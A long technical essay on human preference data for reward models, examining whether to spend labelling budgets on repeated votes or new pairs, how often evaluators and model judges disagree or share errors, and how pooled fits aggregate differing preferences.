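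The best M also depends on the size of the utility gaps. If every pair has a gap of 1, in either direction with equal chance, W is 3.7 times B, and the best M is 5 when a pair costs as much as eight votes. If every gap is 3, evaluators rarely disagree, W is only 0.22 times B, and the best M is 1 at the same costs.

For chatbot responses, c is usually small. A language model can write two more responses cheaply, and the time spent reading them is part of the cost of each vote, because every evaluator has to read both. Pairs are expensive when, for example, each item needs a trial on a physical robot or a prompt from a medical specialist.

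The formula applies to an average of vote shares, but not to algorithms such as ZPG, which need many votes per pair to limit a bias that judging new pairs cannot remove.

### Training on repeated labels

Researchers studied this choice for crowdsourced labels well before RLHF. Dorner and Hardt (2024) summarise the results in *Don't Label Twice*. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found that for some decision-tree learners, many labels on each example worked better than single labels on more examples when the labels were very noisy. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) reported that the benefit of relabelling can depend on the problem and on the learning algorithm's settings. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) found that single labels on more examples were better for fine-tuning language models when the label noise was realistic.

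A more recent experiment favours repetition. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained a neural network to predict which of two poker hands is more likely to win, given both players' private cards and the first three shared cards. A program produces a label by dealing the last two shared cards at random and recording the winner, so the label behaves like a noisy vote. In one of the paper's examples, the better hand wins 67 per cent of deals, which corresponds to a gap of 0.71 under Bradley-Terry.

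The program could deal several times for the same hands and use the majority result, or move on to new hands. With fewer deals per example, the network improved faster at first but generally reached a lower peak accuracy. Using only one deal clearly lowered the peak, and using too many made training very inefficient.

Bertram and colleagues then controlled the noise directly. They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and replaced the correct label with a random wrong digit in 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of draws. The network trained on the most common of M labels for each image, and every label counted towards the budget. The table compares single labels with the best fixed M at each noise level. Bertram and colleagues chose the best M mainly by the network's highest accuracy.

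| Wrong labels | Best M | Labels to reach 98% accuracy: best M | M = 1 | Labels to reach 99% accuracy: best M | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.7 million | 1.1 million | 8.2 million | 28.4 million |
| 40% | 5 | 2.4 million | 2.5 million | 15.4 million | not reached |
| 60% | 11 | 3.2 million | not reached | 11.8 million | not reached |
| 80% | 15 | 8.4 million | not reached | 43.0 million | not reached |

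The best number of labels per image rose with the noise, although the ranking at 20 per cent noise was close. There, the network reached every accuracy level up to 99.2 per cent sooner with three labels per image than with five, and five labels were better only at 99.3 per cent.

However, this experiment mostly tests whether to merge labels before each training step, not whether to label old or new images. After 28.4 million single labels, the network had trained on each image about 470 times, usually with a freshly drawn label. Each step used 256 merged labels whatever the value of M, so a step at M = 5 drew on five times as many raw labels as a step at M = 1. Larger batches of single labels would also have reduced the noise in each step. The difference in raw labels per step may also explain why merged labels beat separate ones in the same paper, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues found.

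The amount of noise is also hard to apply to comparisons. With ten digits, the correct label is still the most common one when 80 per cent of labels are wrong, because the errors are spread across the other nine. In a comparison, repetition helps only if fewer than half of the votes are wrong.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studies a similar choice between good labels at $1 each and weak labels at 10 cents each, for fine-tuning on five yes-or-no tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024. This fits the poker and digit experiments, where cheap labels helped most early in training. But the good labels in this study were not majority votes over weak ones, and collecting more weak labels would not correct an error that all of them share.

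None of these experiments compared a reward model trained on one human vote per pair with one trained on several votes per pair at the same total cost. A direct test would train one model on, for example, 10,000 pairs with one vote each and another on 2,000 pairs with five votes each, then compare the two on new pairs. Chen, Yu and Bowman's experiment comes closest because they fine-tuned language models with realistic noise, and its result favours single labels.

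### Choosing the better of two models

The evidence is stronger when developers use the votes to test finished models. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two reward models ranks pairs more accurately. The developer collects M votes on each test pair, takes the majority label, and picks the model that agrees with more of the labels. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for any two binary classifiers and a large enough budget, one vote per item gives the best chance of picking the more accurate one. They mention reward modelling as an important application.

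Only pairs on which the two models disagree affect the result. Give such a pair a score of +1 if its label agrees with the better model and −1 if it agrees with the worse one. All other pairs score 0. The developer chooses correctly if the total is positive. If a label is right with probability q, the better model is more accurate by ε, and all errors are independent, the average score is

(2q − 1) × ε

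Majority voting raises this average because it raises q. With three votes per pair, the average grows by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Using three times as many pairs instead triples the expected total but multiplies its random variation by only √3. The total therefore grows by a factor of about 1.73 relative to its random variation, so new pairs help more than repeated votes.

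This argument is only approximate, because the chance of a wrong choice depends on rare outcomes far from the average. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact exponential rate at which the probability of such outcomes falls as the sample grows. If the scores +1, −1 and 0 have probabilities x, y and z, each further pair multiplies the chance of a wrong choice by about 2√(xy) + z. When q is one half, a majority is no more accurate than a single vote, so the design with more pairs is better. Dorner and Hardt show that its advantage in the exponential rate grows as q rises.

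For example, suppose the models are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time, each evaluator is right 75 per cent of the time, and the developer can buy 600 votes. With one vote on each of 600 pairs, the developer fails to identify the better model about 2.5 per cent of the time. This rises to about 6 per cent with three votes on each of 200 pairs, and 9 per cent with five votes on each of 120.

The theorem assumes that unlabelled items are cheap and that each vote is right more than half the time on every item. It also assumes that labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better model gets right as on those that only the worse model gets right. The last assumption can fail if the worse model has learned the evaluators' mistakes. Suppose the models disagree on 100 pairs, the better one is right on 60 of them, and evaluators are right 70 per cent of the time on those 60 and 90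 per cent of the time on the other 40. With single votes, the worse model leads by 8 points on average, and collecting more pairs makes the wrong choice more likely. With three votes per pair, the worse model leads by 3.7 points, and with five, the better model leads by 1.1.

Majority voting is usually less useful when pairs vary in difficulty, and the theorem's last assumption is that this loss is not concentrated on pairs that the better model gets wrong. Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of values numerically for small test sets, and one vote per pair was always best. They conjecture that the result holds for test sets of any size.

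Data from professional translators support the same conclusion. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese translation systems. Three people rated every translation, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, some with one rating per translation and others with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

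Riley and colleagues measured how often one study's statistically significant differences between systems all pointed in the same direction in another study of the same design. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable in both languages. They explain that the answer depends on whether documents or raters add more noise, so it could differ for untrained raters. They also note that a stable ranking may be wrong. The raters scored one translation at a time, so how harshly each one scored could affect the result. Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document roughly doubled stability for English-German, compared with assigning translations freely. Pairwise comparisons have a similar advantage because each evaluator sees both items.

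### Why some studies recommend up to 100 responses per item

Repetition can matter more when the aim is to measure how accurate a model is. In the example above, the better model is right 80 per cent of the time but agrees with a single vote only 65 per cent of the time. Judging more pairs once each would make the 65 per cent estimate more precise, but would not move it closer to 80 per cent. With five votes per pair, the model's agreement with the majority rises to 74 per cent.

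If there is no correct answer and people differ, the developer may want the 65 per cent figure. For such cases, *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. The paper proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model would do against a randomly chosen rater, and that scoring against a majority can introduce bias. It also shows that, where a correct answer exists, a panel of three can rank two models in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.

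Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) make a very different recommendation in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated ratings based on real datasets, such as toxicity ratings of social media comments. Model A's responses followed the same distribution as the human ones, while model B's deviated slightly from it. The simulation tested whether a dataset could show that A was better. When the total number of responses across all items was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give the clearest result.

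This result depends on how the test measures error. For each item, it averages the M human responses and the model's responses separately, then takes the absolute difference between the two averages. With few responses, most of this difference is noise, and a small fault in the model hardly changes it.

Suppose that responses to an item have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that model B's average response is 0.1 too high. B's expected absolute error exceeds A's by only 0.006 with one response per item, and by 0.027 with 25. With a budget of 2,500 responses, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.01 in both designs, so only the design with 25 responses per item is likely to detect the fault.

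Much of this benefit comes from averaging out the models' own randomness, because M in Homan and colleagues' simulation is also the number of responses from each model. If the models in the example always gave the same answer to an item, the expected difference would be 4.1 standard errors with one human response and 4.6 with 25. Reward models normally give the same score each time, so repetition helps much less with them.

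Homan and colleagues got the opposite result when they counted the items on which model A's answer was closer to the human average than model B's. Adding items then helped more than adding responses per item, because small changes in the averages often don't change which model is closer.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis by resampling real ratings from DICES, in which the same 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety; D3code, which has offensiveness ratings from 21 countries; and the toxicity ratings. The table gives the best number of responses per item at the smallest budget that could detect the difference, with that budget in brackets. Accuracy here compares the model's most common answer with the raters' most common answer.

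| Measure | DICES | D3code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 (5,000) | 100 (10,000) | 1 (2,500) |
| Mean absolute error | 100 (1,000) | 100 (1,000) | 20 (1,000) |
| Items on which A is closer | 100 (1,000) | 100 (1,000) | 4 (2,500) |

The choice of measure does not explain all of these results, because 40 or more responses per item work best in two datasets even when the measure is accuracy. The design of the simulation probably contributes too. Pandita and colleagues made model B worse by changing a random share of its responses, which spread the fault across all items, so ten conversations with 100 responses each can reveal it. Real models tend to fail on some kinds of items and not others, which increases the between-item variance and makes adding items more useful.

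The DICES simulation also assigned the same M raters to every conversation, so at M = 1 all the labels came from one person. When Pandita and colleagues drew raters separately for each conversation, the best M for mean absolute error fell from 100 to 40. Giving different pairs to different evaluators avoids relying on one person without repeating any pair.

A developer comparing how well two reward models predict vote shares can also use squared error instead of absolute error. Noise in the vote shares raises both models' squared errors by the same amount on average, so the comparison is fair even with one vote per pair.

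### Adding votes only where they are needed

The designs so far collect the same number of votes on every pair, including pairs whose result is already clear. A simple improvement is to ask two evaluators and call a third only if they disagree. This gives the same label as a majority of three, but the example pair with a gap of 1 needs only 2.4 votes on average. If the project stops as soon as one side has three votes, a majority of five needs an average of 3.8 for the same pair.

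Dorner and Hardt suggest that such rules could make repeated labels more competitive, but they do not analyse them. In the earlier example with 600 votes, asking for a third vote only when needed reduces the chance of failing to identify the better model from 6 to about 4 per cent, but one vote per pair is still better, at 2.5 per cent.

Bertram and colleagues tested a more flexible rule for training. Their program collected labels on an image until a chi-square test could reject, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that all ten digits were equally likely. With 20 per cent noise, the rule used an average of three labels per image, and the network reached 99.3 per cent accuracy after 15 million labels, compared with 63 million when every image got five labels. The rule also did best at 40 per cent noise, but did worse than a fixed number of labels per image at 60 and 80 per cent. At 80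 per cent it used an average of 58 labels per image, with a standard deviation of 64, so some images took far more of the budget than others.

A similar rule for comparisons would need at least four unanimous votes to stop. It could also continue for a very long time on nearly tied pairs, so a project needs an upper limit on the votes per pair.

Raising the number of labels per image during training also helped. With 20 per cent noise, a schedule that moved from one label to three and then five reached 99.3 per cent accuracy after 27 million labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) also supports stopping early. In simulations with a budget of 15,000 labels, its method stopped labelling an image once confidence in the answer was high enough. This let it label about 23 per cent more data in one comparison and 50 per cent more in another.

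A project can also use earlier votes to choose new pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items and repeatedly matched items whose comparison was hard to predict. With fewer than 2,500 comparisons, their method recovered the utilities about as well as a Bradley-Terry fit did with more than 17,500 comparisons of random pairs. The advantage seems too large to come from the choice of pairs alone, because under Bradley-Terry, votes on evenly matched pairs would carry less than 50% more information than votes on random pairs in this simulation. Differences in how the two methods fitted the utilities may account for much of the rest.

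Uncertainty about a pair is not always a good reason to ask about it again. If the goal is to select the best ten of 100 essays, the order of the two worst is irrelevant, however uncertain it is. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, developed a method that concentrates evaluations on items near the cutoff, and it beat the few existing alternatives in simulations. They warn against choosing each evaluation only by whether it could change the current selection, because a single evaluation often can't do that but can show where the next ones would be most useful. They also cite evidence that with small budgets, some adaptive methods do worse than dividing the evaluations equally.

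Adaptive collection can bias simple averages. If a third evaluator votes on the example pair only when the first two disagree, the better item's vote share averages 0.761, although its win probability is 0.731. The bias arises because collection stops at a share of 0 or 1 when the first two votes match, and matching votes usually favor the better item. A pooled fit to all the individual votes can still use the ordinary likelihood, because the decision to stop depends only on votes included in the fit.

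## How often do real evaluators disagree, and are their errors independent?

Measuring disagreement requires several judgements on the same pair, which many preference datasets lack. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, points out that PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, assigns one person to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. MultiPref has four judgements per pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trains its reward models on only one of the four, chosen at random, to imitate how RLHF data is usually collected.

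### How often evaluators agree

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair and could call a tie. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant subject, yet Jha finds that they gave different answers from each other on 50.1 per cent of pairs. On 2,885 of the 10,461 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups also agreed on 76.4 per cent of those, so all four gave the same answer on only about 21 per cent of the dataset. Four independent votes on the example pair, whose true gap is 1, would be unanimous 29 per cent of the time.

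*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a system for simulating human feedback, reports that single crowdworkers agreed with the majority of three others 66 per cent of the time. The figure for the example pair would be 65 per cent, so a gap of about 1 reasonably represents an average chatbot comparison. These crowdworkers were the 16 of 34 candidates who had agreed with the researchers' answers more than 70 per cent of the time in a qualifying test.

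Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who judge the example pair independently agree 61 per cent of the time. If the order of the items is random, chance agreement is 50 per cent, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.21. This correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. In one check of the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on the use of personal preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75 per cent of items. They used one answer so often that chance would have produced 97.77 per cent agreement, so κ was slightly negative.

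On graded scales, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The paper classifies about 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs as having diverging preferences.

Filtering can raise these figures considerably. The weighted kappa for the helpfulness scores in *HelpSteer2* (2024) started at 0.465. The project asked up to five people about each item, kept the three whose answers agreed most and removed people who often disagreed with others. This raised kappa to 0.706, and a further filter raised it to 0.791. With binary votes, keeping the three of five that agree most would always give unanimity, even if all five people voted at random. A utility fitted to the remaining votes would exaggerate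 the gaps, as one fitted to majority labels does. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 on 40,476 pairs, but such a figure measures how often people agree only if it covers every answer they gave.

### Noise, near-ties or different tastes

An agreement rate of 61 per cent could arise in several ways. Every pair might have a gap of 1, which everyone perceives with noise. Or 21 per cent of pairs might be so clear that everyone agrees, while the rest are exact ties on which people answer at random. Or 73 per cent of people might firmly prefer one item in each pair, while the rest firmly prefer the other. Extra votes help to find the better item in the first case. Exact ties have no better item to find, and where tastes differ, extra votes measure how many people prefer each item.

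With more evaluators per pair, the mixture of clear pairs and ties would show up as vote shares clustered near 50 and 100 per cent instead of 73. Separating noise from stable differences in taste requires asking the same person about the same pair more than once.

To look for signs of near-ties, Jha sorted MultiPref's pairs by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the responses. The experts' and crowdworkers' majorities differed on 48 per cent of pairs in the most closely matched third, 50 per cent in the middle third and 51 per cent in the least closely matched third. If near-ties explained the disagreement, it should have fallen as the difference between models grew. But the better model sometimes writes the worse answer, so a large difference between models does not guarantee a large difference between their responses.

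The same paper argues that many labels depend on whether experts or crowdworkers give them. The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. Chance could explain a figure of this size. If all four people had the same 82 per cent chance of picking the better item and never called ties, two unanimous groups of two would name opposite winners just as often. Shuffling the four answers between the groups would show how much of the 9.2 per cent depends on which group was asked. Three language models used as judges provide somewhat better evidence that the choice of group matters. They agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'.

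### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 per cent of cases. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so not all the changes were reversals. If every pair had been equally hard, a repeat rate of 68 per cent would correspond to a person choosing their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time.

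Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no stable preference. They draw on survey research, which has found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and call these answers non-attitudes. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from measurement artefacts, such as answers from people who misread the task.

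The paper's evidence consists of ratings from 0 to 100 rather than comparisons. It found 683 cases in PRISM where a person rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 similar pairs differed by at least 15 points. However, the paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points for all the PRISM cases. Since four-fifths of them differed by less than 15 points, the others would have to differ by more than 58 on average, which is hard to reconcile with the examples it describes.

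Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on judging whether the content could support a preference, so other researchers might classify the cases differently.

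The random utility model can allow for part of this variation. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. Their objection concerns answers that reflect no preference, and answers that vary with features the utility should ignore, such as the wording of the question.

Even careless answers that favour neither item can distort a fitted utility. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and answers the rest by tossing a coin. If every annotator tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs, their vote shares imply a utility gap of 0.78 when the true gap is 1, and 2.05 when it is 4. Adding more evaluators of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

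For preference data, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose monitoring annotators by how consistently they repeat their own answers, since an annotator who disagrees with an expert may simply have different tastes. Detecting careless annotators this way takes far fewer repeated pairs when the gap between the items is large. On pairs with a gap of 1, a careful evaluator gives the same answer twice 61 per cent of the time, and one who answers a fifth of pairs at random does so 57 per cent of the time. Detecting this difference takes about 650 repeated pairs per person. On pairs with a gap of 3, the rates are 91 and 76 per cent, and a few dozen repeated pairs are enough.

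An evaluator who often changes their answer on close pairs gives only weak evidence of a non-attitude, because a careful person with stable tastes would do the same. Varying the wording or the order of the items is more informative, since a change that follows the wording cannot be mere noise. But two people can both pass these consistency checks while interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one person who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

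Removing inconsistent people can also introduce bias. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to give more permissive ratings. The rating scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

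### When evaluators make the same mistakes

Suppose that each of M evaluators' errors has variance σ², and that any two evaluators' errors on the same pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean error is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

variance of the mean = (Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²)/M² = (σ²/M) × (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Independent errors would give σ²/M. The panel is therefore worth only

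effective number of evaluators = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

| Evaluators (M) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

If the correlation between evaluators' errors is 0.2, averaging five evaluators reduces error only as much as averaging 2.8 independent ones, and no panel of any size does better than five independent evaluators. Averaging does not reduce the part of the error variance, equal to ρσ², that everyone who judges the pair shares.

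Averaging over pairs can reduce the error that evaluators share. A misleading detail may favour the worse item in one pair and the better item in the next, in which case the errors tend to cancel. For a fixed number of votes, the variance of an average over all pairs is proportional to 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the number of votes per pair and ρ is the correlation between evaluators' errors on the same pair. If ρ is 0.2, five votes on each of 2,000 pairs give 1.8 times the variance of one vote on each of 10,000 pairs. Correlated errors are a further reason to spend money on new pairs.

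Some of the measured correlation between evaluators' errors arises because some pairs are harder than others, not because evaluators share misconceptions. Suppose that half the pairs are effectively ties, on which everyone errs half the time, and that everyone errs 5 per cent of the time on the others. Even if people err independently on each pair, their errors across the whole dataset have a correlation of 0.25. A Bradley-Terry fit already accounts for this, since it predicts more errors on pairs with small utility gaps, but it doesn't account for pairs that mislead people for reasons unrelated to the gap.

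The effective number also does not determine how often a majority is right, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) emphasise in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Suppose each evaluator errs on 26.9 per cent of pairs and ρ is 0.2. If all evaluators give the same answer on a random fifth of pairs and err independently on the rest, a majority of five errs on 15 per cent of pairs. If instead the chance of error varies between pairs according to a beta distribution, a majority of five errs on 20 per cent. An unlimited panel would still err on 5 per cent of pairs in the first case and 15 per cent in the second.

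### Measured correlations

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure error correlation, and preference data rarely include them. The human evidence here comes from a different task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used datasets in which 100 people had judged each item, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The paper treated the majority answer as correct. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, at which five labels would be worth 3.0 to 3.8.

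These figures may understate the problem. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's 100 answers, so the correlation reflects only how much the error rate varies between items. Using the majority as the standard also counts a mistake made by most people as correct.

Language models used as judges make more strongly correlated errors. On the same three datasets, nine models from seven developers were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 2.0 independent votes. On the main language dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94 per cent. Differences in item difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained at most 14 per cent of the gap between predicted and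 actual accuracy. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9 per cent of items.

Hossain and colleagues compared several panels of models on the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel of models | Average accuracy | ρ | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
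| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven of these models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The six frontier models are the three in the second row and three Gemini models. Adding the weaker models to these six doubled the effective number because the two groups made different errors. The majority vote of the panel of three was still the most accurate. On 300 safety comparisons, the same three models individually averaged 71 per cent accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68 per cent accurate.

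The high correlation among accurate models may partly come from wrong reference answers. If 4 per cent of the reference answers were wrong and each model erred independently on another 4 per cent of pairs, each model would appear about 92 per cent accurate, and the correlation between their apparent errors would be 0.46. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the references, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this test for a panel of open-weight models, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong references have little effect on the correlation.

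It is unclear how much using models from different developers reduces the correlation between their errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier models from the same company (0.40) and from different companies (0.42).

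Ignoring the correlation makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs with ten votes each and tested for a difference between two sets of responses. The difference was significant in 79 per cent of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52 per cent when they treated each pair as one observation.

### Biases that no number of evaluators removes

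A shared bias pushes errors in the same direction on many pairs, so averaging over pairs or evaluators does not remove it. Suppose everyone adds 0.5 to the utility of the longer answer, and the worse answer in the example pair is longer. The votes then imply a gap of 0.5 instead of 1, whatever the value of M. Judging new pairs will not help either, because the reward model will learn the length bonus as part of the utility.

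Crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer answers. Answers from the starting model averaged 278 characters, and using a learned reward to choose the best of 16 answers raised the average to 570. Some of the extra length may have made the answers better, so these figures do not measure the size of the bias.

Evaluators' own explanations are not a reliable guide to what shaped their judgements, because people can be influenced by a confident tone without noticing it. A language model classified the reasons that evaluators wrote for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), and only 5.9 per cent mentioned style, while 1.4 per cent mentioned agreement with the user's views or similar factors. The paper takes this as a sign that its instructions kept evaluators focused on substance. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) avoided relying on explanations by comparing overall quality scores with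 separate annotations of errors. Refusals to answer had the strongest effect on the scores, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much less. If the true utility gives more weight to accuracy than evaluators do, a larger panel will still underweight it.

Adding evaluators can make a shared bias more harmful. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied the prevalence effect, in which the frequency of a target changes how readily people report it. Crowds mostly made fewer errors than individuals. But in the two conditions with the most extreme frequencies, larger crowds had higher error rates, because the typical person was wrong more often than right and taking the majority answer amplified that error.

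A preference for the answer shown first is easier to deal with. If the first position adds 0.5 to an item's utility and the better item of the example pair always comes first, the votes imply a gap of 1.5. If each evaluator sees the items in a random order, the implied gap is 0.94, close to the true gap of 1. The order should be drawn separately for each evaluator, because evaluators who see a pair in the same order will share the error.

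Model judges can be very sensitive to order. The three models that Jha tested on MultiPref reversed their preference on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs when the responses were swapped. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people gave stable answers when they later saw the same pair in reverse order, but they were rating how similar the two responses were, which does not depend on order.

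### Choosing whom to ask

Evaluators also differ in skill, so a project may gain more from choosing them well than from adding more of them. Good evaluators are hard to identify without testing them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation in people's consistency. But a test that admits only people who agree with the project's researchers, as AlpacaFarm's did, also selects for any tastes and biases those researchers have.

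The most accurate evaluator is not always the best one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies evaluators who share one utility but differ in ability, so the probability that an item wins a comparison depends on the evaluator's ability multiplied by the utility gap between the items. Once the learner knows which item is better, it can learn the size of the gap only from an evaluator who sometimes errs.

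For a known gap, the best level of ability is the one that maximises Fisher information. One vote provides ability² × p(1 − p) of information about the gap, where p is the evaluator's chance of choosing the better item. For a gap of 1, this is 0.20 at an ability of 1, rises to 0.44 at 2.4, then falls to 0.28 at 4 and 0.005 at 10. The most informative evaluator is right about 92 per cent of the time, so smaller gaps require more skilled evaluators.

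The learner does not know the gap at the start, so Barnett and colleagues choose the evaluator whose answer should most improve the learner's current estimate. They simulated 21 evaluators with abilities from 0 to 4 who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Over 100 questions, their method was more accurate than always asking the most able evaluator, choosing one at random or always asking one with an ability of 1. The method began with able evaluators, who could establish the order of the items, and then moved to less able ones to learn the sizes of the gaps.

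The simulation assumes that the learner knows each evaluator's ability and that no evaluator has systematic biases. If less able evaluators also share a preference for long answers, their extra mistakes will reflect that preference instead of the gap in utility between the answers. Barnett and colleagues suggest modelling such biases explicitly and letting an evaluator's ability vary by topic. Their method also requires all evaluators to have the same utility, and they leave differing utilities to future work.

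## What does adding evaluators achieve when they want different things?

So far the evaluators have shared one utility and disagreed only because of noise or carelessness. When people want different things, we can measure more precisely how the population would vote on a pair with a larger M, but the item that wins the vote can still have the lower average utility.

### Votes compress strong preferences

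Suppose that each person has their own utility gap for a pair and votes according to Bradley-Terry. If a project picks evaluators at random, the chance that a vote favours A is

pooled win probability = average over all people of F(own gap)

An analyst who fits one utility to the votes and reads it as the evaluators' average utility treats the average of F(gap) as F(average gap). The two can differ greatly because F is curved.

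Three groups of equal size might have utility gaps between A and B of +5, −1.2 and −1.2. The average gap is +0.87, so A has the higher average utility. The groups vote for A with probabilities of 0.993, 0.231 and 0.231, which gives a pooled win probability of 0.485. If everyone had the average gap, it would be 0.704. The first group's preference is about four times as strong as the others', but its probability of voting for A is less than twice as far from one half.

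Adding evaluators makes the majority more likely to pick the wrong answer. A majority of five randomly chosen people picks A, the right answer, 47 per cent of the time. This falls to 38 per cent with 101 people, 18 per cent with 1,001 and 0.2 per cent with 10,001.

The vote share can also be a poor guide to what most people prefer. If 60 per cent of people have a gap of −0.2 and the rest have a gap of 3, A gets 65 per cent of the votes even though most people slightly prefer B.

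### A pooled fit orders items by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's votes but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such votes orders items by Borda count, which is an item's average probability of winning a vote against a randomly drawn alternative.

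Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that an item with a larger share of wins has a higher fitted utility. At the best fit, each item's expected share of wins equals its actual share. For an item with fitted utility t, the expected share is the average of F(t − r) over the fitted utilities r of the alternatives. This average is the same increasing function of t for every item, so a larger share requires a larger t.

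The proof assumes unlimited votes and lets each item take any score. Real reward models calculate all scores from shared parameters, which can cause further errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that when scores are weighted sums of features, the fitted model can rank one response below another even if every evaluator prefers the first.

If evaluators never err, an item's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. A person's top item therefore counts the same whether they need it desperately or like it only slightly more than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which support low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which benefits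 the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average utility rank items in the same order if people's utilities vary around each item's average independently and in the same way for every item. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people's utilities vary much more for the grants than for other content.

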